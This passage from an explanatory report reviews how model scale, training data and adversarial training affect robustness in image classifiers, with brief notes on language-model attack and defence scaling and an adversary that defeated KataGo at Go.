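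### Larger models without adversarial training

Ordinary training, which doesn't use attacks, has become much more accurate, but early evidence suggested that more accurate classifiers were less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. The size of the perturbation needed was linear in the logarithm of the error rate.

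Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a more favourable trend for 36 newer vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet photographs with visible changes, such as shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns or blur, and on artistic renderings of the same classes. They measured how often a model failed on images of a kind it normally gets right. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

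Large models usually train on large datasets, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of ten times more parameters stayed at 12.5. Model size does not fully explain robustness either. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images, about half the rate that the joint formula predicts for it. It had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, less than 1% as many as some of the other models.

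These tests measure how a classifier copes with unusual images. The changes are large, but unlike the attacks behind the other figures, they are not chosen to do the most damage to a particular model. A model can therefore improve on these tests and still have no defence against PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as the next thing to test. On their own tests, targeted training helped more than size. After they fine-tuned a small network on images with geometric patterns, it came close to human accuracy on such images, as did DINOv2-B, which took far more training. The small network's new robustness carried over to patterns of other shapes but not to new colours.

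Howe and colleagues, as summarized by Zimmerli and colleagues, found that larger language models are not consistently more robust. At a fixed model size, attackers currently gain more from extra computation than defenders do. But computation used for defence is more effective in larger models, so scale might eventually favour the defender.

Some AI safety researchers conclude that making systems more capable will not by itself make them robust. A striking example comes from Go, where Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in 2022 that beat a superhuman version of the program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Others think today's systems are vulnerable because they are still incompetent in many ways, and that these weaknesses will fade as the systems improve.

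For image classifiers under small perturbations, the evidence favours the first view. When Carmon and colleagues added half a million images to ordinary training, their classifier became more accurate but had no robustness. Capability still helped a great deal when training included an attack. Every CIFAR-10 record since 2021 described here used images from better generative models, and larger networks made better use of those images. With a hundred million generated images, the 18-layer network of Gowal and colleagues reached 58.5% accuracy under attack, and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%.
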